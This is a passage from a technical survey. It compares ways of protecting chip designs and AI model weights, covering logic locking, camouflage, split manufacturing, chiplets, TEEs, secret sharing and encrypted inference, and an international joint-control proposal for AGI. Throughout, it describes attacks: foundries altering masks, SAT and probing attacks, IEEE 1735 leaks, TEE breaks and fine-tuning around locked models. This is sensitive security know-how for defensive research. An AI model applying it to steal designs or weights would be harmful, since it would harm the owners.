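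The foundry can defeat this by changing the chip. Power and ground wires run close to every cell, so a small change to one mask is enough to fix an input permanently at 0 or 1. If the foundry does this to the random source, every later chip generates the same pair of keys, and one genuine message from the designer unlocks them all. If the designer unlocks chips only on its own premises, the foundry could instead force the signature check to accept anything and supply the locking key it had obtained by probing. Foundries already own tools for repairing defective masks, which would make such a change far cheaper than a new set of masks. The foundry could also ship the genuine order before altering the mask, so that the designer never received an altered chip.

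Engels and colleagues reached these conclusions by analyzing published techniques and did not unlock a real chip this way. Their case is strong because it rests on a property shared by every locking scheme they surveyed. How much skill and time it would take to unlock a particular chip is less certain.

Locking can also create a new weakness in a chip that handles secrets. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* reports tests of three kinds of lock on open-source encryption circuits. A wrong locking key reroutes signals, and a carefully chosen wrong key could expose more than 70 percent of an encryption key. An attacker who also controlled other inputs could get the whole encryption key.

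### Camouflaged gates

In one well-known camouflaged design, the same layout can work as a NAND, NOR or XOR gate, depending on which contacts conduct electricity and which are dummies. The two kinds of contact are hard to tell apart in images of the chip. Other designs use transistors that look identical but contain different amounts of dopant, the impurity that controls when a transistor switches on.

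If a circuit has ten camouflaged gates that could each be any of three types, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible circuits. An attacker with a working chip can treat each unknown gate as part of a key and use the SAT attack. Knechtel and colleagues report that this defeated designs with as many as 256 camouflaged gates. Camouflaging every gate would defend better, but the three-way gate uses 5.5 times the power and four times the area of an ordinary NAND gate and is 1.6 times slower. Designers therefore tend to camouflage only some gates, which makes the SAT attack easier.

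Better imaging can also show directly which contacts are dummies. Real and dummy contacts collect different amounts of electric charge, and an electron microscope can detect the difference.

The foundry knows which contacts are real and which dopant each area receives, so a designer who distrusts it has to add the secret later, in a place the foundry does not control. One method has a trusted BEOL foundry build the disguise into the upper wiring. Some of the vias there are magnesium, which conducts, and others are magnesium oxide, which does not. Magnesium oxidizes quickly, so it is hard for someone who opens the chip to tell the two apart.

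Another method is to program the gates after manufacture. *Post-Manufacturing Programmable Camouflaged Logic* (Mai, 2020) describes DARPA-sponsored work in which the foundry makes identical gates and a trusted facility then sets each one's function by applying a raised voltage. The voltage permanently shifts the point at which selected transistors switch on. The method works with ordinary manufacturing processes, and the owner can erase the gates within seconds if someone tampers with the chip.

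Mai's team demonstrated the method on 65- and 28-nanometer test chips, but the benchmark circuits had average overheads of 8.3 times for delay, 4.7 times for power and 5.6 times for area. With overheads that large, a designer might do better to have an ordinary circuit made at an older, trusted foundry. The overhead would be easier to accept if everything worth hiding were in a small part of the chip.

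### Locking the FEOL

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing: Lock the FEOL, Unlock at the BEOL* describes a way to combine locking with split fabrication. The designer adds key gates to the circuit, and the untrusted foundry makes them along with the rest of the FEOL. The key bits come from small cells that always output 0 or 1, not from a memory, and the wires connecting these cells to the key gates run entirely through the BEOL.

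The secret here is random, whereas most split-chip defenses try to disguise patterns left by design software. The software also places the constant cells at random, and their wires rise straight into the upper layers, so an attacker can't use distance or direction to match a cell to its key gate. Electrical load, loops and timing don't help either, because the cells only hold a fixed value.

The researchers used 80 key bits and ran the network-flow attack on the resulting design. The attack got about 49 percent of the bits right, no better than guessing. Larger test circuits grew by about 4 percent and used about 5 percent more power. The c7552 circuit, where key gates made up a much bigger share of the design, grew by 21 percent.

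The same idea can work without splitting the chip. The foundry makes every metal layer and connects the key gates to contacts on the chip's surface. A trusted packaging plant then wires each contact to 0 or 1. Such a plant can cost as little as $50 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a BEOL foundry. The researchers call this "poor man's split manufacturing". This method avoids having to match two foundries' processes, but it gives the foundry all the ordinary wiring, so only the key remains secret.

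The formal claim is narrower than it first appears. The paper defines a scheme as secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of finding connections that make the circuit work correctly. Its theorem, however, applies to an attacker who follows the network-flow strategy. The proof gives the attacker a one in two chance of guessing each key bit, so the chance of getting all 80 is

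*(1/2)⁸⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²⁴*

This holds only if the locked circuit reveals nothing about the key. The 2022 version uses random gate insertion, which OMLA and similar attacks target without a working chip. If an attack could predict each bit with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors, it would have about a one in 4,600 chance of recovering the whole key. Even a partly wrong key would reveal most of the design. Both versions of the method let the designer choose any locking technique, so one that resists these attacks would make the argument much stronger.

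The method assumes that buyers are trustworthy, so it avoids the SAT attack and the probing of finished chips. It therefore suits much the same products as ordinary split manufacturing.

### Whether a proof could settle the matter

Part of the difficulty is that a lock has to do two things that conflict. *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes* (2019) refers to work by Zhou that used learning theory to analyze the tension between causing many errors and resisting the SAT attack. A simple calculation shows why the tension exists. If every wrong key gives a wrong answer for at least a fraction e of all inputs, its chance of surviving q random queries is at most (1 − e)^q. The expected number of wrong keys that survive is therefore at most

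*2ⁿ × (1 − e)^q*

For a 128-bit key and an error rate of 1 percent, 10,000 queries reduce this to less than 0.00001. The answers then almost certainly rule out every incorrect key, although calculating a correct one could still take a very long time. A lock that causes frequent errors has to rely on that calculation being hard, and lookup tables are meant to make it so. If the lock is instead meant to force an attacker to make many queries, errors have to be rare.

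Supporters of formal methods can reasonably say that stating assumptions is better than waiting for each new lock to fail. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) presented a new attack and a defense it called provably secure. The attack guesses a key, runs the synthesis software again, and compares the result with the locked circuit. The attacker doesn't need a working chip but has to know which software and settings the designer used.

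Engels and colleagues reply that the assumptions usually leave out what a foundry can do. Researchers commonly assume that the attacker can query a chip but cannot open it or alter a mask. Engels and colleagues accept that locking can work under those limits, and that it can stop a single rogue employee, or a thief who intercepts the layout of a military chip but never obtains the chip. But they conclude that it cannot stop a determined foundry from pirating chips, and that research on locking needs "a fundamental rethinking".

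Designers could add shields that detect probing, but Engels and colleagues regard these as obstacles rather than solutions. The researchers who proposed locking the FEOL also acknowledge that a foundry could alter masks to disable the lock. They suggest inspecting finished chips for changes, but this would miss a foundry that altered the masks only after completing the genuine order. Commercial incentives may offer more protection in practice, since a major foundry would risk its reputation and contracts by selling pirated chips. These incentives are weaker for the many small foundries that make prototypes and short runs.

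Uneven testing has made the dispute harder to resolve. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) found that some researchers added locks until the circuit grew by 5 percent, while others simply chose a key length. Anti-SAT's designers tested it on six small circuits and gave the SAT attack ten hours. Shamsi, Li and colleagues, who included a DARPA official, wrote that it was a challenge to develop cheap locks and camouflage that withstand the latest attacks.

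### Encrypting the design itself

A cipher can protect design files more directly, but only if the software that uses them does not leak their contents. The IEEE 1735 standard lets a company sell a circuit block as an encrypted file. The customer's design software decrypts the block internally, so the customer can build it into a chip without reading it. In 2017 Chhotaray and colleagues at the University of Florida reported serious flaws in the standard. They recovered the entire text of a protected block without its key by repeatedly changing parts of the encrypted file, giving it to the software and studying the error messages. They could also add a hardware Trojan to a block and produce a file that still complied with the standard. The attacks exploited the standard's poor use of the cipher without breaking the cipher itself.

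Karn and colleagues encrypt the gates of a circuit. Their method first rewrites the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates and records each gate as a 0 or a 1. It encrypts this string with AES and turns the result back into gates, producing a scrambled circuit with the same wiring. A second circuit corrects the scrambled one's outputs. The manufactured chip contains both circuits and combines their outputs with XOR gates. Key bits control whether each output is inverted before it is combined.

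The method did well against attackers without a working chip. OMLA did no better than guessing on the larger circuits, and the program that recognizes circuits scored 26 percent, slightly lower than with lookup tables. MuxLink reached about 70 percent on some large circuits, but only when the researchers gave it the two parts separately. The method also used less area and power than the three locks the researchers compared it with.

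Karn and colleagues left the case of an attacker who has a working chip to future work, and their design appears very weak against one. Inverting one input of an XOR gate only inverts its output, so a wrong key can only invert some of the chip's outputs. An attacker could send one input to a working chip, compare its outputs with those of the locked design, and see which ones to invert. The scrambled structure might still make the design hard to understand, but it would not stop a foundry from selling copies.

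Other recent designs also borrow from cryptography. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) uses ciphers made for small devices, which reduces the hardware overhead that deterred earlier designers. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) builds on a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. Part of the motivation is that a stolen key can expose the complete design under a traditional lock. A stronger cipher makes the key harder to calculate, but if the chip still needs a fixed key while it runs, a foundry can try to probe the chip for it.

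## Locking a model with a key or sharing its weights as secrets

A developer can lock a neural network much as a designer locks a chip, so that it works properly only for someone with a key. Stronger methods keep the whole model encrypted until it reaches a shielded processor, or split its weights into random-looking shares that several parties use to run the model together without assembling it. Shielded data center processors now run a model only a few percent slower, but running one from shares can take thousands of times longer. To control a powerful model jointly, governments would therefore probably have to share its decryption key and trust whoever operates the machines.

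### Networks that need a key

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava published an early design in 2020. As *AdvParams* (2021) describes it, they trained a network with an algorithm that depends on a key, and the network then worked normally only on a specific hardware device. Other designs bring in the key at different points:

- **Input:** In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), the key scrambles small blocks of each image before training. The network learns to recognize scrambled images and does badly on ordinary ones, or on images scrambled with another key.
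- **Middle layers:** Some networks need extra data, called passports, partway through the computation.
- **Weights:** *Deep-Lock* (2020) disguises the weights using a master key and a substitution table, a common component of ciphers. With the wrong key, the network classifies at random.
- **Hardware:** *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes chips whose circuits the owner has deliberately aged in a random way. The owner fine-tunes the model to suit them, and on other chips its accuracy falls to about 10 percent, no better than guessing. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) instead ties the key to small manufacturing differences that are unique to one device.

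*AdvParams* compares five designs and reports an accuracy of around 90 percent for each with the key. Without the key, its own method lowers accuracy by up to 88 percentage points.

These figures show that the wrong key does not work, but a thief could pick any key and fine-tune the stolen network until it works with that one. How much training this takes depends on how much the lock leaves intact. Scrambling the input leaves all the trained weights readable. Disguising only a few weights may not help much either, as Zhang and colleagues found when they hid the largest 1 percent. If a strong cipher encrypts every weight, the thief has only the architecture and has to train a new model. *Deep-Lock* reports that its method withstands fine-tuning. A more informative test would measure Martic and colleagues' difficulty score for a missing key instead of missing layers.

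A long key also gives less protection if a partly correct one works. In *IDEA* (2024), each user has a 1,024-bit key that software hides in the input images. One wrong bit reduces accuracy by about 4 percent, and 13 wrong bits reduce it by more than 40 percent. There are too many keys to try them all, and a random key would probably give no useful clues because about half its bits would be wrong. But someone with a nearly correct key could flip one bit at a time and keep every change that improves accuracy.

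The *IDEA* method also helps the owner trace leaks, because the owner can extract a user's key from a single encoded image with more than 97 percent accuracy. This discourages users from sharing their keys, but to trace a leak the owner needs an image that a pirate has encoded.

In *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP*, Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to applying logic locking to neural networks. An attacker who can query a working model can train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation, without finding the key. The paper proposes altering the model's predictions so that copies trained on them perform badly while the original model's accuracy stays the same. This makes the working model less useful to the attacker as an oracle. A chip designer cannot easily do the same because a chip has to give exact outputs.

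### Encrypting the model until it runs

A customer who has both the locked network and its key can run it anywhere. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher and release the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE). *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format for distributing language models. A typical release of the key works like this:

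1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own server.
2. The data center's operator starts a TEE and loads the program that will run the model.
3. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it, using a private key from the manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program, and confirms that the processor's firmware is current and its debugging functions are off.
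5. If everything matches, the server sends the model's key in a form that only this TEE can read. The TEE then decrypts the weights inside its shielded memory.

Attestation shows which program is running on which kind of processor, but not whether the program has bugs or whether someone has tampered with the wiring around the processor.

Data center GPUs with built-in shielding have largely removed the slowdown that led earlier designers to shield only part of a model. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that shielding reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 by 4 to 8 percent, and by less with larger batches or longer inputs. They also ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights entirely inside the TEEs of Intel CPUs, and found that these CPUs could be cheaper or more secure than GPUs for some uses.

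*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a performance loss on the newer B200 processor of about 1 to 3 percent with careful configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Confidential.ai, the company behind the test, has a commercial interest in the technology. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but encrypting traffic to the CPU and between GPUs causes delays. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites similar findings and notes that loading a different model takes longer in confidential mode. A data center that runs one large model continuously therefore has little reason to shield only part of it.

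Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial TEEs, however. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory access. Others require physical access, for example to place a device between the processor and its memory. The most damaging attacks extract the key that signs attestation reports, which lets the attacker forge a report and receive the model's key on an unprotected machine. Manufacturers can block many software attacks with updates, but they often exclude physical attacks from their security claims. The data center's operator, whom the TEE is supposed to keep out, has the best opportunity to attack physically.

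A developer can split the model's key among several holders. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a method called Shamir's secret sharing, in which the secret is a polynomial's value at zero and each holder gets its value at a different point. Suppose the secret is 7 and the polynomial is the line 7 + 4x. The holders at points 1, 2 and 3 receive 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can work out the line and recover 7, but a single holder learns nothing about the secret because a line through one point can have any value at zero. With a polynomial of degree *t*, it takes *t* + 1 holders to recover the secret.

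This arrangement protects the model only until the holders release the key. The complete weights are then on one machine, and whoever controls it is a single point of failure. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the files can be terabytes in size but are trivial to copy for someone with unthrottled access. Once a copy has been made, the holders cannot recall it by refusing later requests for the key.

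### Running a model from secret shares

Several parties can also split the weights into shares and never put them back together. For a weight of 7, one party could hold 12 and another −5, which add up to 7. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, as it does for SLIP's masks. If it wraps at 101, −5 becomes 96, and 12 + 96 = 108, which wraps around to 7. The first share is random, and each possible weight has exactly one second share that fits, so the party holding 12 cannot rule out any weight.

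No amount of computing power can recover a weight from one of its two shares, whereas a shard contains real weights that a thief can study or build on. The parties do usually learn the model's architecture and the length of each input.

To multiply the weight by a known input of 4, each party multiplies its own share. The results are 12 × 4 = 48 and −5 × 4 = −20, which add up to 28, the same as 7 × 4. If the input is also secret, the parties have to communicate. Techniques for calculating on such shares are called secure multi-party computation (MPC). *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) explains that MPC systems commonly multiply with Beaver triples, sets of random numbers prepared in advance.

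Call the secret input *x* and the weight *w*. The parties already hold shares of two random numbers, say *a* = 10 and *b* = 3, and of their product *c* = 30, but none of them knows these numbers. They then reveal only the differences *x* − *a* = −6 and *w* − *b* = 4. The answer is

*xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)*

which is 30 − 18 + 40 − 24 = 28. Each party can calculate its own share of this sum, because the numbers that are still secret are only added together or multiplied by known ones. The differences reveal nothing about the input or the weight as long as the parties use each triple only once.

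The same approach works for training. In *CryptGPU* (2021), three parties can train a model on secret-shared data and end up with shares of the trained model, so no single party learns the data or the weights.

The parties can also change their shares over time, for example by adding 20 to one and subtracting 20 from the other. Copies stolen at different times then don't fit together, as with Long and colleagues' transformed shards.

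### What the calculations cost

A language model also contains many steps that are neither addition nor multiplication, such as comparing numbers. These need many more messages and usually dominate the cost. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for private inference, including these three:

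| System | Setting | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected time, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties with GPUs, excluding preparation | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties on a 20-gigabit local network | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties with CPUs | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |

Run normally, a 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token. Even at SIGMA's projected speed, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours. SIGMA also needs a trusted dealer to generate key material in advance. Das and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model would need about 1.4 terabytes of key material, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a 9.4-gigabit network. The parties cannot reuse this material for another query.

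The systems in the table rely on different assumptions, so their times cannot be ranked fairly. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs in the review. Figures for a single system can also differ. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, while the table's figure of 164 seconds excludes the time for processing the prompt.

Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee that parties will not collude if one provider runs all their machines in the same place. But separating the machines slows every exchange. For the 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic per token for the systems that set this limit. A 100-megabit-per-second connection would need 24 to 77 minutes just to carry the traffic for one token.

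A fast result may also come from a system that does not hide the weights from the machines running it. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server system that is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA and needs 20 to 24 percent less key material. By default, it protects the user's prompt and treats the weights as public. It can also work with secret weights, but keeping a model from its hosts is not its main purpose.

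Most of these systems also assume that every party follows the instructions, even if it tries to learn from what it sees. Das and colleagues found this assumption in 55 of the 62 systems. Rival governments or companies would probably want protection against parties that cheat. *MOZAIK* (2026) tested a small network and found that inference with this stronger protection took about six times as long as with the weaker version for a batch of 64 inputs. For 10,000 inputs, it could be up to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

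Progress on larger models has also stalled. The largest model in the review that ran with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and nobody had run a larger one by July 2026. Leading models have more than a trillion weights, so although secret sharing is a practical way to store a frontier model, it is not yet a practical way to run one.

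### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer do the whole calculation, so it avoids the constant messages of MPC and doesn't depend on separate parties refusing to collude. But Huang and colleagues explain that in its usual form, the customer encrypts the prompt while the server keeps the weights unencrypted. The host can't see the customer's data but has the whole model.

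A group could instead encrypt the weights too and require every member's private key to decrypt an answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists homomorphic encryption as a possible way to share control of a model. Encrypting the weights would add to the already very large amount of computation required. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, which the computer must regularly remove through a slow process called bootstrapping.

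*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that producing one token with GPT-2 small under encryption took 544 seconds on an H100. *EncFormer* (2026) gives about 4.2 milliseconds for unencrypted inference with a GPT-2 model on an older A100, so encrypted inference was roughly 130,000 times slower. Kanpak and Unat estimate that Llama-3-8B would need about 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for the same model with a different design. In both systems, the server holds the weights unencrypted.

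Accuracy is a smaller problem than speed. *MOAI* (2026) reports that the errors added by encryption had a negligible effect on Llama-3-8B. Some of the faster reported speeds depend on handling many tokens at once. For example, *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) claims 1.61 seconds per token with 1,000 tokens.

### Joint control of a frontier model

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines shared model governance as an arrangement in which nobody can train or run a model unless all parties agree. In 2018, Martic and colleagues wrote that homomorphic encryption and MPC were the only existing techniques for this. They proposed dividing a model's layers as a way to handle larger models.

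The most specific proposal for governments is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all nine, if technically feasible, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

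Dividing the weights is mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has created AGI. Half of the data centers would be on US territory. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centers. Forethought argues that joint control would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, and that pooling resources could give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

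The model for the organization is Intelsat, which several countries created to run a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system, while a private US company managed it for the first 15 years. Members also shared technical information, which would be riskier for AGI. One objection raised in the paper's online discussion is that an international project would spread the technology. Two replies are that the founders could receive only encrypted pieces of the weights, and that countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to build their own models.

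Deadlock is the most obvious danger. If all nine members had to agree, any one of them could prevent the others from using the model. With a threshold of six, four members could block its use. Lowering the threshold makes deadlock less likely but collusion easier, because at five, any five members could decrypt the weights without the others. Members could also lose their shares. With a threshold of six, the model would be unrecoverable if four members lost theirs and nobody had a backup.

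Forethought's voting rules address some of these problems. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could veto these decisions because the other voters could not reach two-thirds without it. But a decryption threshold that only counts members would let six of the other eight founders combine their parts without US consent, even though the voting rules would forbid it. Requiring the US part for every decryption would prevent this, but it would also let the United States block all use of the model.

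A powerful member could also coerce the others. The United States would need to pressure or deceive only five of its partners, several of which depend on it for defense. Forethought responds that the partners would have leverage because some of them supply equipment essential for making advanced chips, and that they would bargain harder if they formed a coalition before negotiating with the United States. These arguments are more convincing before the model exists, because once one country has a working copy of AGI, it may care less about keeping its suppliers' cooperation.

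Collusion is difficult to detect because combining shares may leave no trace. Members could keep their shares in tamper-resistant devices that respond only to an attested machine and record every request. That would make it harder to decrypt the weights secretly, but each government would have a motive to break into the device it was guarding. Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make information security harder, and that the bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind its competitors.

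The hardest problem is protecting the weights after a legitimate decryption. If six members approve the use of the model in a US data center, a TEE will hold the complete weights in a building that one member controls. The members could require the machine to request the key again at every restart and could shut it down with a kill switch, but neither measure would help if the host had already copied the weights. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* described the use of TEEs for shared control as hypothetical. The low overhead of newer processors makes it more practical, but the host still has physical access to them. MPC would avoid assembling the weights, but at current speeds the nine countries would wait hours for each answer.

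## Building from separately made parts: chiplets and separately trained modules

A designer can also divide a product into components, have different parties make them, and join them at the end. The components of a chip are chiplets, small dies that a packaging plant connects into one product, and those of an AI model are modules that different teams train on different data. Chiplets can hide part of a design from each factory at a moderate cost. Separately trained modules mainly keep data private, because each one normally runs on a base model that all the teams share. Someone who has the base model and steals a module therefore gets a working model.

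### Joining finished dies

AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell products built from chiplets, mainly to reduce cost and get more working chips from each wafer. The 2026 paper *2.5D Root of Trust* notes that one company designs nearly all the chiplets in a typical product and a second company makes them. It predicts that future products will mix chiplets from many companies, some of them untrustworthy.

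In *3D Integration*, Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019) describe four ways to combine layers of circuitry. A factory can stack dies and connect them with metal columns that run through the silicon, or it can bond two dies face to face at their top metal layers. The third method, called 2.5D integration, places dies side by side on an interposer, a base layer that carries the wires between them. In the fourth, the factory builds several layers of transistors in sequence, so there are no separate dies to join.

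The first three methods avoid much of what made split fabrication impractical, because no factory has to finish another's wafers. A chiplet arrives with its own transistors and wiring, and engineers can test it before joining it to other parts. Tezzaron, the company that advertises a split-fabrication service, outlined the idea in 2008.

### What each die maker can infer

The simplest option is to hide the wires between chiplets in a trusted interposer. Each chiplet maker sees its whole block but not how the blocks connect, much as in ordinary split fabrication. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, cite a scheme of this type that added about 14 percent to power and 12 percent to delay in small test circuits.

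A designer can hide gates as well as wires by giving an entire sensitive block to a trusted factory. Patnaik and colleagues tried this on a DARPA test design that combines a processor with encryption, signal-processing and GPS blocks. They treated the GPS block as the secret and laid it out for a trusted 90-nanometer factory, while everything else went to an untrusted 45-nanometer factory.

| Version | Silicon area | Power | Delay |
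|---|---|---|---|
| All at the untrusted 45 nm factory | 1.57 mm² | 430 mW | 4.41 ns |
| GPS at 90 nm, the rest at 45 nm | 2.56 mm² | 561 mW | 5.08 ns |
| All at the trusted 90 nm factory | 10.58 mm² | 1,488 mW | 5.84 ns |

The mixed version is far better than making everything at the trusted factory, but the secret block takes up 45 percent of the silicon even though it contains only about 16 percent of the logic cells.

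With an older factory, the designer can hide even less. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Best of Both Worlds*, found that circuits took about 12 times as much area at 180 nanometers as at 45. Stacked dies normally need the same outline. If a share *x* of the gates moves to the old process, the two dies match in size when

*12x = 1 − x*

which gives *x* = 1/13, or about 8 percent. That may not cover everything the designer wants to protect.

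In 2019 Patnaik and colleagues knew of no attack that could work out missing gates from the rest of a design. But the untrusted factory sees every wire that leads to the missing block, and could often tell what the block is for. If the block does a standard job, such as processing GPS signals, the factory could design a replacement without recovering the original. The factory may also have made the previous version of the chip, or be able to buy one. By comparing the two layouts, it can find the new parts and concentrate on those.

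A designer who can't accept an old process can have untrusted factories make both dies and a trusted plant add the wiring between them. If the contacts on the two dies lined up, a foundry that made both could stack them and obtain the complete circuit. Patnaik and colleagues therefore place the contacts at random and connect them through extra metal layers that only the trusted plant makes. These layers contain small switch boxes, each joining four outputs to four inputs in one of 4! = 24 ways. Camouflaged vias hide the arrangement from anyone who opens the finished chip.

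The test assumed an attacker who already knew which outputs and inputs shared a switch box. The attacker recovered about 30 percent or more of most netlists, but roughly half the output bits of the rebuilt circuits were wrong. An attacker with a working chip could use the SAT attack, which solved four small circuits in 8 to 16 hours but couldn't finish any of four larger ones in 72 hours.

At a fixed clock speed, the protected version of the DARPA design used 6 percent less power than a flat chip, while a protected image-compression circuit used 9 percent more. These figures understate the power that the protection adds, because stacking normally saves power by shortening wires, so an unprotected stack would probably have used less than a protected one.

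### Routing untrusted chiplets through a trusted base layer

An interposer can also control what the chiplets do to each other. An earlier paper with the same main title, *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), assumes that the chiplets contain hardware Trojans or run malicious software. It proposes an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wires, as the only route between chiplets. The interposer can use an old process such as 65 or 90 nanometers, so a trusted domestic factory could make it. The system's vendor would buy powerful chiplets on the open market and use trusted facilities only to make the interposer and do the final assembly.

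Each chiplet connects to an interface in the interposer that has a fixed identity number. The interface adds this number to every request, so a chiplet can't send requests under another chiplet's identity. The interface also delivers only the messages addressed to its chiplet, so the chiplet can't read traffic meant for others. Monitors check each request for shared memory against a list of permissions and block any request the list doesn't allow. In one simulation, several processor cores shared a signal-processing task. When core 2 tried to overwrite the address where core 1 stored its result, the monitor blocked the write and returned an error.

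A second kind of check inspects the data itself, for example to stop a core from writing a particular encryption key to shared memory. This kind of check is probably easier to evade, since a malicious core could invert every bit of the key before writing it.

The 2020 team laid out a system with 64 small ARM cores in four chiplets, four memory chiplets and a 90-nanometer interposer. With 16 permissions of each kind per monitor, it used 13 percent more power than the same system without the security features, had 1 percent more delay and needed no extra die area. Each time the team doubled the number of permissions, most of the overheads roughly doubled too.

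Those monitors don't cover cache coherence, the system of messages that keeps different cores' temporary copies of memory consistent. A Trojan can follow the coherence protocol and still claim exclusive ownership of another chiplet's data, collect the confirmations, and write false data back to main memory. The 2026 version of *2.5D Root of Trust* describes checkers in the interposer that compare coherence messages with each chiplet's permissions. On a 64-core design, the checkers slowed a standard set of programs by about 4 percent on average, and by more when a program often fetched data from beyond its local caches. Some mixtures of programs ran faster because the checkers also removed unnecessary traffic.

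The 2026 paper also reports that the secured system used 3.2 percent less power than an unsecured one. But the unsecured system had a passive interposer, while the secured one moved voltage regulators and network circuits into the base layer, so the saving doesn't show that the security features use no power.

A trusted base layer doesn't hide a chiplet's design from its maker, and it can't detect when a chiplet returns a wrong answer from its own calculations. The checkers halt the whole system when they detect a forbidden coherence request, so a Trojan could shut the system down by sending one. A malicious chiplet could also measure delays on the shared network to infer what its neighbors are doing. The 2026 paper lists this threat, but checking permissions might not prevent it, because it doesn't require a forbidden request.

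The approach suits government agencies that need a few large, specialized systems. The 2020 paper cites two DARPA programs that fit its assumptions: CHIPS, which promoted standard connections so that designers could combine ready-made chiplets, and SPADE, or Secure Processing Architecture by Design.

### Training modules on separate data

AI researchers first trained modules separately to reduce communication between processors, not to keep secrets. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of processors constantly exchange updates. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of this exchange by training a seed model on mixed text, copying it, and training each copy on one type of text, such as legal or scientific writing. The copies did not communicate while they trained separately.

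The resulting experts can work together by combining their predictions:

*p(next word) = Σ p(next word | domain) × p(domain)*

Suppose the text so far looks 80 percent legal and 20 percent medical. If the legal expert gives the word "appeal" a probability of 0.5 and the medical expert gives it 0.05, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. Li and colleagues could also average the experts' weights to get a single model, which worked because all the experts had started from the same seed.

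A model combining eight experts of 1.3 billion weights each had an average perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for a single 1.3-billion-weight model trained with the same amount of compute. The combined model had an advantage in the comparison because it had about eight times as many weights.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) joined the experts more closely. It combined them into a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several parallel blocks and a router chooses which blocks process each token. The parallel blocks came from the separate experts, and the experts' remaining weights were averaged. The whole model was then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning requires data from every domain in one place, so the method doesn't suit owners who refuse to share their data.

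Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that requirement. Their method, developed at the Allen Institute for AI with several universities, works as follows:

1. An organizer trains a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. The owner trains the new expert and its routing vector on 50 billion tokens of private data and leaves everything else unchanged.
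3. The owner sends back the new expert and its routing vector but keeps the data.
4. The organizer puts all the experts side by side and combines their routing vectors into one router.

The router multiplies each token's internal representation by every routing vector and picks the experts with the highest scores. For a token represented as (1, 2), a public vector of (1, 0) scores 1 and a math vector of (0, 1) scores 2, so the math expert ranks higher. Each owner's vector starts as an average of numerical summaries of its documents, which helps the router send similar text to that owner's expert.

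The experts can be combined because each one was trained to work with the same unchanged public model. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training, the combined model's average score fell to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9. The table compares the full method with training on pooled data, using public text and three simulated private collections of math, code and educational text.

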